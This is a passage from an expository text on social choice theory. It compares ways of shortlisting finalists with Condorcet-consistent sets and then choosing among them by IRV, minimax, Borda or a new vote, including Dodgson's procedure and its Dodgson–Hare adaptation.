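Each candidate on the left now has the same results against the right-hand copy as *c* had, either before or after the reversal. The rule would therefore exclude any left-hand candidate who joined the right-hand copy on their own. The first condition implies that the list would then be the same as without the newcomer, and the second implies that it would still be the same if all the left-hand candidates joined at once. The list for the whole field would therefore contain only candidates from the right. The same argument with the sides exchanged shows that the list would contain only candidates from the left. This is a contradiction, because the list cannot be empty.

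All tournaments of a given size can be paired in this way, so a stable rule selects *c* in at least half of them. The same is true of every other candidate, so the rule selects at least half of the field on average. The bipartisan set contains exactly half on average. A candidate belongs to it if and only if they are more likely to win than lose against an opponent drawn from the safe lottery over the other candidates. These two probabilities are never equal, and reversing the candidate's results swaps them, so *c* belongs to the bipartisan set in exactly one tournament of each pair.

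If there are ten candidates and coin flips decide every pairwise result, the bipartisan set has five members on average, while the top cycle contains all ten 96% of the time. The average gives every tournament equal weight, so it is a poor guide to public elections. A rule can also be stable and produce short lists without being sensible. One that reverses every result and then takes the bipartisan set is just as stable and narrow, but it would elect a Condorcet loser. Brandt and colleagues rule this out by also requiring that a candidate in the set stays there if their results improve. With two further conditions, on how the rule treats similar candidates and evenly balanced tournaments, the bipartisan set is the only rule this narrow that meets all the requirements.

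The proof also settled whether another narrow set, Schwartz's tournament equilibrium set, is stable. Nobody had known for more than two decades. Researchers then proved that counterexamples with about 10^136 candidates exist, but could not write one down. Brandt and colleagues used a computer to find a tournament of 13 candidates in which one candidate is outside the set both before and after the reversal. Making two copies of the other 12 gives a counterexample with only 24 candidates.

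### Finalists whom most voters find unacceptable

None of these sets depends on whether voters find the finalists acceptable. The top cycle excludes any candidate ranked last by a majority, which Felsenthal calls an absolute loser, but a ranking does not show which candidates a voter could accept. In the 15-voter election, nobody ranks A first, so if every voter accepted only their favourite, A would be a finalist whom nobody accepted.

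Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask voters to mark the candidates they approve of as well as ranking them all. Their disapproval Smith set is the top cycle of a modified set of comparisons, in which the support for candidate c over candidate d is:

support(c, d) = (voters who approve c but not d) + (voters who approve neither and rank c above d)

Voters who approve both candidates do not count, even if they prefer one of them. The candidate with more support wins the comparison, and equal support is a tie.

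The main guarantee is that if at least one candidate is approved by every voter, the set contains exactly the candidates whom everyone approves. Suppose everyone approves c and at least one voter disapproves of d. That voter supports c over d, and nobody supports d over c, so c beats d. Any two candidates whom everyone approves tie 0–0, so together the candidates whom everyone approves form the smallest dominant set.

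This can exclude a Condorcet winner. In the 100-voter election used to illustrate Borda's objection, A beats B 51–49, but 49 voters rank A last. Suppose A's 51 supporters approve both A and B, and the other 49 approve only B. Everyone approves B, so B is the only finalist. But if A's supporters approved only A, A would beat B 51–49 and become the only finalist. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful and leave such incentives for later work.

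The guarantee applies only when at least one candidate has unanimous approval. If each voter approves only their favourite, the modified comparisons have the same results as the ordinary ones, so A remains a finalist in the 15-voter election even though nobody approves A. If the three voters in the first example approve nobody, W is still a finalist, along with the other three candidates. Dong and colleagues found that the set included a candidate without majority approval in one of nine surveys from political elections and in 106 of 600 artificial elections.

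To require broader support, they first apply another test and then take the disapproval Smith set of the candidates who pass. In this test, a group of voters who all disapprove of a candidate can block that candidate if the size of the group, divided by the number of voters who approve of the candidate, is greater than the share of candidates whom the group does not unanimously prefer to the one being blocked. If more voters disapprove than approve, they can always block the candidate, so every finalist has the approval of at least half of the voters. Even 20 voters out of 100 can exclude up to about a quarter of the field if they coordinate, however the others vote.

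The combined rule can leave no finalists. In the 15-voter election, if everyone approves only their favourite, no candidate has more than six approvals, so the test blocks them all. That may be a good result when a society is deciding which policies to permit, but an election for an office that must be filled would need a fallback, such as reopening nominations.

### How generous a shortlist should be

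A final rule that elected W in the first example would be hard to defend, since every voter prefers Z to W. Admitting W to a shortlist is a smaller mistake, because the second stage can still reject W. If the second stage is a new vote, nobody has W as their first choice, and the main drawback is that voters spend time on a fourth candidate. If the second stage is a lottery with equal chances, W wins a quarter of the time.

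Excluding W conflicts with the majority principle, because two of the three voters prefer W to X and would have a complaint if X won. But the same two voters also prefer Z to X, and Z is in the final. Whenever the uncovered set excludes a candidate, some finalist beats everyone that candidate beats. The majority therefore still has an alternative to the winner, which is a good reason to accept a shorter list than the top cycle.

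Choosing the Copeland winners, Y and Z, as finalists does not give this protection. If Y wins, two of the three voters would have preferred X, but X was excluded. Z does not beat Y, so this majority has no alternative in the final.

Stability also matters in an election with a second campaign, because an excluded candidate may withdraw before the final vote. The top cycle is a reasonable choice for such an election, since it is stable and easy to explain, and voters can reject a weak finalist themselves. If a lottery or a fixed order makes the final choice, voters cannot reject W, so the minimal covering set or the bipartisan set would be safer. Both are stable and never include a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival.

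## Picking the winner by counting the same ballots again

Officials can use the ranked ballots that identified the finalists to choose between them. They delete the excluded candidates from every ballot, close the gaps and apply any voting rule to the shorter rankings. *Source code for pref_voting.combined_methods* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2022) runs any rule on the candidates another rule has selected. Counting the same ballots again spares voters a second trip to the polls, but they get no chance to reconsider, so when there is a cycle the winner can depend on which rule officials apply.

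The best-known methods for this second count are IRV, the Borda count and minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat has the smallest margin. None of them would elect a finalist like W, whom every voter ranks below Z. W has no first choices under IRV while Z remains, scores less than Z on every ballot under Borda, and has the largest possible defeat under minimax. A second count by any of these methods therefore removes the worst weakness of the top cycle without a narrower shortlist.

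### Three rules applied to the 15-voter election

With D deleted, the 15 voters rank the finalists as follows:

| Voters | Ranking of the finalists |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 5 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |

With D excluded, IRV eliminates C, who has four first choices. Those four voters prefer A to B, so A wins 10–5. On the full field, D holds the six first choices that would otherwise go to A, so A has none and drops out first. C drops out next, and B beats D 9–6. Including D therefore changes the winner from A to B, even though D cannot win either way.

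Minimax among the finalists also elects A, whose 3-vote loss to C is smaller than B's 5-vote loss to A or C's 7-vote loss to B. If minimax were applied to all the candidates, A would tie with D, who loses to each of the others by 3 votes. A tie-break could then elect D, the Condorcet loser.

Under the Borda count, A gets 16 points (6 × 2 + 4 × 1), B gets 16 (5 × 2 + 6 × 1), and C gets 13. A and B also tie when all the candidates are included, with 25 points each. A committee that used Borda would need a tie-breaking rule, such as electing whichever of the two beats the other, which here is A.

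| Rule | All four candidates | Finalists only |
|---|---|---|
| IRV | B | A |
| Minimax | A and D tie | A |
| Borda | A and B tie | A and B tie |

The Equal Vote Coalition, a group that campaigns for new voting methods, recommends using minimax to choose among the finalists. It opposes using IRV for this because an IRV count leaves some rankings unused. In the example, the count never uses the second choices of the six voters who rank A first or the five who rank B first. The group also opposes Borda because it gives voters an incentive to vote insincerely.

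### The methods of Tideman, Woodall and Benham

There are several ways to combine the top cycle with IRV. Green-Armytage, in *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, compares four:

- IRV among the finalists removes everyone outside the top cycle once, then runs IRV.
- Tideman's alternative method also begins by removing everyone outside the top cycle. It then eliminates the finalist with the fewest first choices, finds the top cycle of the remaining candidates, removes everyone outside it, and repeats these steps until one candidate is left.
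- Woodall's method runs IRV on the full field and elects the member of the top cycle who survives longest.
- Benham's method eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices from the full field until one of the remaining candidates beats all the others.

All four methods always elect a member of the top cycle. This is least obvious for Benham's method, which never computes the top cycle. But while any member remains, no candidate outside the top cycle can beat everyone left. If only one member remains, that member beats everyone else left and wins.

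In the 15-voter election, Tideman's method elects A, just as IRV among the finalists does. Woodall's and Benham's methods elect B, because they leave D in the count and A drops out first. A different set of 15 ballots separates the methods in another way:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | B, D, A, C |
| 6 | C, D, A, B |

Here A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so all four are finalists. D has no first choices and drops out under every method. A beats both remaining candidates, B and C, so Tideman's and Benham's methods elect A. IRV among the finalists instead goes on to eliminate A, who has four first choices, and B then beats C 9–6. Woodall's method also elects B.

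| Method | Original 15 voters | Different 15 voters |
|---|---|---|
| IRV among the finalists | A | B |
| Tideman | A | A |
| Woodall | B | B |
| Benham | B | A |

Green-Armytage expects the four to agree in the vast majority of elections, and does not choose between them.

### Failures caused by the elimination count

A rule is monotonic if ranking the winner higher can never make that candidate lose, and ranking a loser lower can never make that candidate win. All four methods fail this test, as does ordinary IRV. Green-Armytage's example has 23 voters:

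| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 7 | A, B, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 6 | C, A, B |

A beats B 13–10, B beats C 17–6 and C beats A 16–7. C has the fewest first choices and drops out, so A wins. If two of the ten voters who rank B first instead rank C first and B second, the first choices become 7 for A, 8 for B and 8 for C. A then drops out and B beats C 15–8, so the two voters get their favourite elected by ranking it lower.

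Every head-to-head majority stays the same, so A, B and C are the finalists in both counts. The failure comes entirely from the elimination count, where a small shift in first choices changes who drops out first and therefore which two candidates reach the last round.

Voting can also backfire on people who rank the candidates sincerely. Suppose four voters rank the candidates ABC, five rank them BCA and six rank them CAB. A drops out and B beats C 9–6. If two more people vote ABC, the first choices are 6, 5 and 6, so B drops out and C beats A 11–6. The two newcomers prefer B to C, so they would have preferred the result if they hadn't voted. The finalists are again the same in both counts.

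Replacing IRV cannot remove this second problem entirely. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner sometimes gives voters a worse result than if they had not voted.

### Failures caused by a change of finalists

Extra support can also hurt a candidate by removing someone else from the final. This example, also from Green-Armytage, has 23 voters and four candidates:

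| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 8 | A, C, B, D |
| 3 | B, A, C, D |
| 7 | C, B, D, A |
| 5 | D, B, A, C |

A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. D loses to B and C but beats A 12–11, so all four are finalists. Under IRV, B drops out first with three first choices, then D with five, and A beats C 16–7.

Two more people then vote for A and rank nobody else. A now beats D 13–12, so D is no longer a finalist. Without D, the five ballots that ranked D first count for B from the start. The first choices are 10 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C. C drops out and B beats A 15–10, so A loses because two more people voted for A.

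Tideman's method fails in the same way. IRV on the full field would still elect A, as would Woodall's and Benham's methods, because ballots that rank only A do not change the order in which the other candidates drop out before A wins. The failure therefore comes from recalculating the finalists.

Minimax among the finalists avoids both this problem and the failure of monotonicity, at least when no pairings tie. Suppose the winner, A, gains support and nothing else changes. Some finalists may drop out, but nobody can join, since every outsider still loses to every finalist. The remaining finalists beat everyone who drops out, so all the remaining finalists' defeats still count. A's defeats cannot grow, and no other finalist's worst defeat can shrink, so A still wins.

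This reasoning does not protect the winner under Borda. Suppose there are five candidates with these margins:

- P beats Q by 1 and T by 21.
- Q beats R, S and T by 1 each.
- R beats P by 5, and S and T by 1 each.
- S beats P by 1.
- T beats S by 1.

All five are finalists, because P, Q and R form a cycle, S beats P and T beats S. When every voter ranks everyone, Borda ranks the candidates by total margin. P leads with 1 + 21 − 5 − 1 = 16, and R is next with 6. If one voter then moves P from just below S to just above, P beats S by 1. S now beats nobody and T beats only S, so neither is a finalist. Among P, Q and R the totals are −4, 0 and 4, and R wins. P loses because ranking it higher removed T from the final, and P's lead had depended on beating T by 21.

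### Protection from excluded candidates

Despite these failures, applying a rule only to the finalists prevents excluded candidates from affecting the result. Adding or removing one of them changes neither the finalists nor how the ballots rank them against each other. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) calls this condition Smith-IIA, where IIA stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives.

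IRV among the finalists and Tideman's method meet the condition. Woodall's and Benham's methods do not, because if D withdrew from the original 15-voter election, their winner would change from B to A. A committee choosing among these four methods can therefore make the excluded candidates irrelevant or guarantee that a ballot for the winner alone never hurts the winner, but not both. A committee that wants both protections can use minimax among the finalists.

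Green-Armytage also simulated how often a losing candidate could help elect someone they preferred to the original winner by withdrawing. With 15 candidates and four political dimensions, this was possible in 54.6% of elections under plurality rule and 29.8% under IRV, but only 2.5% under IRV among the finalists. Most of the improvement comes from electing Condorcet winners, who still win when a rival withdraws. Woodall's and Benham's methods also had a rate of 2.5%, although they let excluded candidates affect the count.

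### How often insincere voting could work

Green-Armytage's 2011 simulations also compare how often voters could gain by misreporting their preferences. In the main model, 99 voters and a few candidates have random positions on one or more political dimensions, drawn from a bell curve. Voters prefer candidates closer to them. Another model gives every voter a random ranking. Each setting has 10,000 simulated elections, so sampling error is at most about one percentage point.

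An election counts as open to manipulation if some group of voters all prefer another candidate to the sincere winner and could elect that candidate by changing their ballots. To keep the calculations manageable, everyone in the group has to cast the same ballot. The figures are therefore minimums. These are the results for four candidates:

| Rule | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 4 dimensions | Random rankings |
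|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV among the finalists | 33.5% | 10.7% | 3.2% | 18.0% |
| IRV | 32.5% | 11.9% | 4.4% | 24.1% |
| Minimax | 35.1% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 98.7% |
| Plurality | 54.9% | 49.2% | 41.9% | 99.9% |
| Borda | 82.5% | 73.4% | 69.7% | 99.8% |

Tideman's method has almost the same figures as IRV among the finalists, and Woodall's and Benham's are never more than a point lower in this table. The minimax and Borda figures are for the full field. The Borda figures are a poor guide to Borda among the finalists, because that method always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one.

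With two or more dimensions, IRV among the finalists is far more resistant than minimax, but the difference nearly disappears with one dimension. Preferences in partisan elections largely follow a single left-right scale, so the 33.5% may describe such elections better than the 10.7%.

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2016) reached a similar result in a later, larger comparison, *Statistical evaluation of voting rules*. They tested 54 rules and found IRV and "Condorcet–Hare" the hardest to manipulate, apart from dictatorial rules. Condorcet–Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses IRV with all the candidates.

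### Why burying works less often under IRV

Suppose 100 voters have these sincere preferences:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C |
| 35 | B, A, C |
| 13 | C, A, B |
| 12 | C, B, A |

A beats B 53–47 and C 75–25, so A is the only finalist. B's 35 supporters could bury A by ranking C second. C would then beat A 60–40, while A would still beat B and B would beat C 75–25, creating a cycle.

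The trick works under minimax. B's worst defeat is by 6 votes, A's is now by 20 and C's is by 50, so B wins. It also works under Borda, where B gets 122 points, A gets 93 and C gets 85. It fails under IRV, because C is eliminated with 25 first choices and A still beats B 53–47.

B's supporters already rank B above A, so moving A further down takes no first choices away from A while B remains in the count. Burying A this way can bring other candidates into the final, but it defeats A only if A then has the fewest first choices at some stage.

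A moderate candidate is often in that position. Purple, the Condorcet winner in Foley and Maskin's example, has the fewest first choices, with 25% against 45% for Red and 30% for Blue. If Red supporters who make up 21% of the electorate ranked Blue above Purple, Blue would beat Purple 51–49 and complete a cycle. Purple would then drop out first and Red would win. Minimax would be slightly safer, because 26% of the electorate would have to switch before Purple's worst defeat exceeded Red's.

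IRV on the full field cannot reward burying, but it can reward compromising, in which voters insincerely rank an acceptable rival first to stop someone worse. Foley and Maskin calculate that in Alaska's special election, Begich would have won instead of Peltola if 3% of the electorate had moved him from second choice to first, above Palin. Those voters would not have needed to compromise if IRV had been applied only to the finalists, because Begich was the only finalist. Green-Armytage notes that the combined methods reward compromising only when there is a cycle.

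### When IRV is safe from manipulation

In *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, Durand (2025) finds that manipulation cannot succeed when there is a "super Condorcet winner", a candidate with more than an average share of first choices in every group of candidates that includes them. That means more than half in a group of two, more than a third in a group of three, and so on.

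To elect another candidate *d*, voters who prefer *d* would have to get the super Condorcet winner eliminated before *d*. But everyone who ranks the super Condorcet winner first among the remaining candidates prefers that candidate to *d*, so they have no reason to help. Their votes give the super Condorcet winner an above-average share, so that candidate cannot come last. Durand extends the result to IRV among the finalists and to the methods of Tideman, Woodall and Benham.

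In the 100-voter example, A is a super Condorcet winner, with 40% of first choices. Purple, with 25%, is not one, and neither was Begich in Alaska, with 28%. Durand found a super Condorcet winner in 94% of elections constructed from Netflix ratings and 96% of those based on real political ballots. The 96% figure is less certain than it looks because it comes from 162 elections that Durand varied slightly to produce 10,044, filling in incomplete rankings at random.

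*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) compares more rules using a simple model of a large electorate, in which a share θ of voters have the same ranking and the others rank the candidates at random. Each rule has a threshold for θ, below which manipulation is almost always possible and above which it is almost never possible.

The threshold for minimax is 1/7, and a short calculation shows why. Let *c* be the candidate at the top of the shared ranking. Supporters of a rival, *d*, try to bury *c* below a third candidate, *e*. The voters who still favour *c* over *e* are those who rank *c* above both rivals, which is everyone with the shared ranking and a third of the others:

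θ + (1 − θ)/3

Only half of the voters with random rankings, or (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate, prefer *d* to *c*. If *c* has more support than this in every comparison, *d* cannot win under minimax. *c*'s lowest support equals this share at θ = 1/7, or about 14%.

For IRV the threshold is zero, so any shared tendency is enough in a sufficiently large electorate. With five candidates, the threshold is 50% for Borda and 25% for Black's method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. With three candidates and no ties, Black's method is the same as Borda among the finalists, so its result suggests that Borda is a poor second stage where voters are likely to be strategic. The order of the thresholds closely matched the order of the manipulation rates in both of Durand's collections, except for a few rules such as Bucklin and Coombs.

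When θ is zero, every ranking is equally likely. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) proved in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* that, in this case, the share of elections open to manipulation under IRV stays below 100% however large the electorate. Kim and Roush proved in 1996 that under minimax the share tends to 100% as the electorate grows.

All these figures measure opportunities, not how often voters would use them. To succeed, a group may need thousands of people to know the likely result and coordinate their ballots while their opponents do nothing. De Panafieu and colleagues suggest treating the figures as a measure of regret, meaning how often a group of sincere voters would afterwards see that other ballots would have served them better. This makes the large gap between Borda and IRV more persuasive than a difference of one or two points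 between the methods that use IRV. The polling website CIVS, in *The Marquis de Condorcet*, considers IRV a reasonable way to complete a Condorcet count when burying is a serious concern.

### The dispute over public elections

Governments have rarely used Condorcet methods to fill public offices, so the main evidence for them comes from simulations and from ballots that people cast under other rules.

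Foley and Maskin think these methods would help moderate candidates. They illustrate this with a guess at what would have happened if Rob Portman, a retiring Republican senator, had run as an independent in Ohio in 2022. They give J. D. Vance 46% of first choices, Tim Ryan 38% and Portman 16%. Portman would come last under plurality rule and drop out first under IRV. But he would beat Vance 54–46 and Ryan 62–38, because Ryan's supporters prefer him to Vance and Vance's supporters prefer him to Ryan. Foley and Maskin expect more such candidates to run if they have a realistic chance of winning. They acknowledge that nobody knows how serious strategic voting would be in practice.

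Defenders of IRV replied in 2025 that such arguments rely on unrealistic assumptions about voters and leave out the roles of parties and campaigns. They also warned that a Condorcet method cannot guarantee that a genuine Condorcet winner is elected, and might elect someone most voters oppose.

The 100-voter example shows how that could happen. If B's 35 supporters rank C above A, and A's 40 supporters also rank C above B, C beats A 60–40 and B 65–35. C then appears to be the Condorcet winner, although 75 voters sincerely rank C last. C is also the only finalist, so no second-stage rule can correct the result. IRV on the full field would eliminate C first and elect A. However, the second-stage rule affects whether voters try the tactic. Under IRV among the finalists, B's supporters cannot elect B by burying A, so they have less reason to try it.

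Foley and Maskin propose another safeguard. Their rule works like Benham's method but eliminates candidates by a "diversity score" instead of by first choices. A candidate's score is the number of different rankings, each submitted by at least 5% of voters, that put the candidate first. A moderate's supporters often disagree about who should come second, so moderates tend to score well.

In Alaska, Begich scores 3, and Palin and Peltola score 2 each. If Peltola supporters making up 12% of the electorate moved Begich from second place to below Palin, they would create a cycle. IRV among the finalists would then eliminate Begich, who had the fewest first choices, and elect Peltola, so the tactic would work. Under the diversity rule, Palin would have the lowest score and drop out, and Begich would beat Peltola 46–43.

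But a small change in the ballots could remove this protection. One of Begich's three groups, the voters who ranked only him, made up 6% of the electorate. If slightly more than 1% of the electorate had moved out of that group by ranking Palin second, the group would have fallen below the 5% cutoff and Begich's score would have dropped to 2, level with Palin's. The rule breaks such ties by first choices, so Begich would have been eliminated and Peltola would have won. Foley and Maskin chose the cutoff using ballots from Alaska and Maine, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

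Later evidence also weakens the claim about moderates. An earlier simulation by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, based on a large survey of American voters, found Condorcet winners much closer to the median voter than IRV winners. It assumed that every voter knew each candidate's exact position and ranked all four. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) added more realistic behaviour, including incomplete ballots, and most of the difference between the two methods disappeared.

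Foley and Maskin's own example shows how incomplete ballots can have this effect. Purple beats Red only because Blue's supporters rank Purple second. If they ranked Blue alone, Red would beat Purple 45–25 and Blue 70–30, and win under both systems. More than 99% of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner, so the choice of second-stage rule did not affect these results. The simulation also chose the candidates at random, so it does not test whether more moderates would run.

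Foley and Maskin encourage states to try Condorcet voting, while the critics want private organisations and then cities to use it first. Starting in cities seems wiser, since a local trial could show whether voters bury rivals or leave rankings blank before a state relies on the method. The few known cycles in American public elections have also occurred in cities, so a trial there is more likely to test the second stage.

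Officials would also need a way to check the result. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections* (2023) outlines an audit that samples ballots to confirm the finalists and then the IRV or minimax count between them. To show that the reported group is the smallest possible, the audit checks that no single candidate could be removed. But in Good's example of two cycles of three, the full group of six passes this check, although only three belong in the final. Confirming a chain of wins from each finalist to every other would fix this. If two finalists tie, the proposed audit requires a full hand count.

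## Letting people vote again among the finalists

Officials can also hold a new vote among the finalists. By then the voters know the first result, have had time for more discussion and have fewer candidates to consider. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) worked out such a procedure for committees in 1876.

### Dodgson's procedure

Dodgson belonged to the governing body of Christ Church, an Oxford college, which voted on appointments and on the design of a new belfry. In December 1873 it tried a points system of his that resembled Borda's. McLean (2019), in *Voting*, recounts that a candidate called Becker came first with 48 points and one called Baynes second with 47, but that Baynes won when the members voted between the two. Within months Dodgson had switched from points to head-to-head majorities. His third pamphlet on the subject, *A method of taking votes* (1876), has these steps:

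1. Each member writes down one option and signs the paper. If more than half choose the same option, it wins.
2. Otherwise, the chairman reads out the list of options without saying who chose which, and the members rank the rest on their papers.
3. If one option beats every other head to head, it wins.
4. If there is a cycle, the members debate further. They keep the options in the cycle and strike out those that lose to all of them.
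5. The chairman announces how many changes of votes each remaining option would need to beat all the others.
6. Members may alter their papers. If this produces a Condorcet winner, that option wins. If the cycle persists and nobody will make another change, there is no election.

Any member may object to a proposed winner or list of finalists and demand a vote between their own choice and the proposed winner or one of the finalists. If the objector's choice wins because some members voted against their own written rankings, those members must correct their rankings and the process starts again.

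By Camion's theorem, step 4 keeps exactly the top cycle when there are no ties. In the 15-voter election, the members would strike out D. Eight votes win a comparison, so the chairman would announce that A needs two more votes against C, B needs three more against A, and C needs four more against B. If two of the nine voters who prefer C to A changed their minds, A would win.

Dodgson refused to force a result because the college's rules awarded a post to the candidate with "the greatest number of votes". In a cycle, every candidate loses to somebody, so any member could appeal against the winner on that ground. He also let members rank "no election" among the candidates from the start, because a member might prefer a vacancy to some candidates but not to others. A city that needs a mayor can't leave the post vacant until a later meeting, as a college can. The last step also helps members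 who want a vacancy, because they can keep a cycle going by refusing to change their votes.

Debate could end a cycle by leading members to judge the options on one common scale, such as cost. Citizens who took part in Deliberative Polls, which survey people before and after organised discussions, moved closer to judging options this way, especially on less prominent issues. However, *Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom*, a summary of a 2021 paper by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy, reports that deliberation does not always improve a group's preferences.

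### The rule now called "Dodgson's method"

In modern voting theory, "Dodgson's method" elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on individual ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Dodgson's own procedure used the count of swaps only to inform the debate, and he never proposed that it should decide an election.

Dodgson also used the number of changes each candidate would need to become the Condorcet winner to criticise other rules. In one of his examples, with 15 voters, candidate d beats a and b by 11–4 each and loses to c by 8–7, so d would need only one change. But IRV eliminates d first, because d has three first choices and the others have four each, and then elects a, who would need six changes. Dodgson thought d ought to win if anybody did, but he concluded that a persistent cycle should lead to no election.

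Peter Fishburn attached Dodgson's name to the rule in the 1970s. Brandt, in *Some Remarks on Dodgson’s Voting Rule*, quotes Fishburn's admission that this "may be a bit unfair". The difference matters here because the modern rule can elect a candidate outside the top cycle. Brandt gives an example with 29 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 10 | D, A, B, C |
| 8 | B, C, A, D |
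| 7 | C, A, B, D |
| 4 | D, C, A, B |

D loses to each of the others 15–14, so D is the Condorcet loser. A, B and C form a cycle with much larger margins: A beats B 21–8, B beats C 18–11 and C beats A 19–10. D needs only three swaps to become the Condorcet winner, because one voter could move D from last place to first. C needs four swaps, A five and B seven, so the modern rule elects D, even though a majority ranks D last. Under Dodgson's own procedure, the members would strike out D before the chairman announced the numbers.

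### Why burying cannot keep the Condorcet winner out

Dodgson knew that members could create a cycle on purpose. He published the tactic, which is to "vote against the most popular" when choosing between two unwanted options. He thought members would use it less if they first wrote down their rankings without knowing how the others were voting. These papers would be signed, so anyone who later voted against their own ranking would have to do so openly.

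*A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis* (Green-Armytage, 2023) gives another reason a second vote could protect against this tactic. Suppose X is the Condorcet winner when everyone votes sincerely, and some voters who prefer Y to X misreport their rankings to help Y. If everyone else still votes sincerely and Y becomes a finalist, X is a finalist too.

The *Online Appendix to “A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis”* proves this as follows. The voters who prefer Y already rank Y above X, so they cannot take any votes away from X in that comparison, and X still beats Y. Since Y is a finalist, Y reaches every other candidate. X therefore reaches them all through Y, so X is also in the top cycle.

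Burying X can therefore never make Y win at the first stage. If burying X makes Y a finalist, X is a finalist too, and a majority prefers X to Y. Y may still win if the second stage is an automatic count of the same ballots, but in a new vote the voters in that majority can adjust their votes.

The guarantee fails if other voters are insincere too. In the earlier example where two camps buried each other's favourites, the only finalist was a candidate whom most voters sincerely ranked last, so there would be no second vote to correct the mistake.

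The guarantee is weaker if the sincere preferences already form a cycle. Suppose the rule always elects a finalist, and X wins under sincere voting. If voters who prefer Y to X get Y elected by misreporting their preferences, at least one member of the sincere top cycle is still a finalist. If Y is in the sincere top cycle, Y is such a member. Otherwise, X beats Y under sincere preferences, and the earlier argument shows that X is still a finalist.

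X can lose its place when Y is in the sincere top cycle. In the 15-voter election, IRV among the finalists elects A if everyone is sincere. But B's five supporters prefer C to A. If they ranked C first, C would have nine of the 15 first choices and win immediately, and A's supporters would have no second vote in which to respond.

### The Dodgson–Hare procedure

Green-Armytage adapts Dodgson's procedure to public elections by letting candidates withdraw and by using IRV's elimination rule, which Thomas Hare proposed, to end persistent cycles:

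1. Voters rank the candidates. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate wins.
2. If there is a cycle, officials remove everyone outside the top cycle, and any finalist may withdraw. If one of the remaining candidates now beats all the others, that candidate wins.
3. Otherwise, voters rank the remaining candidates on new ballots. Officials again remove everyone outside the top cycle, and candidates may again withdraw. If there is still a cycle, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices and check again for a Condorcet winner.
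4. They repeat step 3 until somebody wins.

With three finalists, at most one extra vote is needed, because eliminating one leaves a head-to-head contest. With *k* finalists, up to *k* − 2 extra votes may be needed. A city that wants at most one can use IRV on the second set of ballots to choose among the finalists. Green-Armytage (2014), in *Direct voting and proxy voting*, proposed a similar procedure for votes on policies, in which proposers could withdraw their proposals.

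The main example has 100 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 45 | A, B, C |
| 10 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 35 | C, B, A |

B is the Condorcet winner, beating A 55–45 and C 65–35. If A's 45 supporters bury B by ranking C above B, C beats B 80–20. A still beats C 55–45 and B still beats A 55–45, so all three are finalists. IRV among the finalists would then eliminate B, who has only 20 first choices, and elect A.

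Under Dodgson–Hare, C can prevent this by withdrawing. That leaves A and B, and B wins without a new vote. C's 35 supporters all prefer B to A, so they would probably welcome the withdrawal.

If C stays in, the 55 voters who prefer B to A can guarantee that B wins by putting B first on their new ballots. C's supporters would have to rank B above C, their first choice, but C would lose to A anyway. B can also win with fewer changes. If eight of C's supporters put B first and everyone else repeated their earlier ballots, B would have 28 first choices and C 27, so C would be eliminated and B would beat A 55–45.

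But if everyone repeats their earlier ballots, A wins, so the second vote helps only if enough people realise what happened. Green-Armytage thinks this might be easy when the candidates stand on a left-right scale with A and C at opposite ends, because 45 voters who rank the far end above the middle look suspicious. It would be harder in a case like Minneapolis in 2021, where none of the three finalists was a natural middle candidate. The 45 voters might also sincerely prefer C to B, which would make the cycle real. A city with secret ballots cannot ask voters to explain their rankings, as Dodgson's committee could when members signed their papers.

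### When candidates have a reason to withdraw

Green-Armytage proved that withdrawals can always undo a successful manipulation of this kind if all voters and candidates have positions on one line and prefer whoever is closer to them. Suppose X is the sincere Condorcet winner and Y is to the left of X. To stop X from winning immediately, Y's supporters must make a third candidate, Z, beat X.

Z must be to the right of X. If it were to the left, the voters who prefer Z to X and those who prefer Y to X would both be groups at the left end of the line, so one group would contain the other. Since X sincerely beats both Y and Z, even the larger group is a minority, and its votes alone could not make Z beat X. Because Z is to the right of X, it is closer to X than to Y, so it would rather withdraw and let X win. Any other such candidates have the same reason to withdraw.

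With two dimensions, C may prefer A to B even though all of C's supporters prefer B to A. Green-Armytage places A at (0, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (2, 0), with C's 35 supporters at (2, 1). The remaining voters' positions give the same four rankings as before. C is 2 units from A and about 2.24 from B, so C has no reason to withdraw to help B. C's supporters are 2 units from B and about 2.24 from A, so they would have to help B themselves in the second vote.

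Withdrawal can also settle a cycle that comes from voters' sincere preferences. In a cycle of three, any one finalist can withdraw, which elects the candidate they beat. If Minneapolis had allowed withdrawals after the count, Arab could have made Gordon the winner instead of Worlobah by withdrawing. If two of the three finalists are closer to each other than to the third, one of them can always withdraw to stop the third from winning.

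A single candidate's decision could therefore override the result of the count, so the other finalists would have reason to bargain over it. Electowiki's *Candidate withdrawal option* notes that a candidate could demand policy concessions in return for withdrawing. In the 100-voter example, C could demand them from B. A's supporters would then have given bargaining power to the candidate they like least. This is another reason for them not to bury B. Electowiki suggests asking candidates before the election which rivals they prefer, so that voters can predict who would withdraw.

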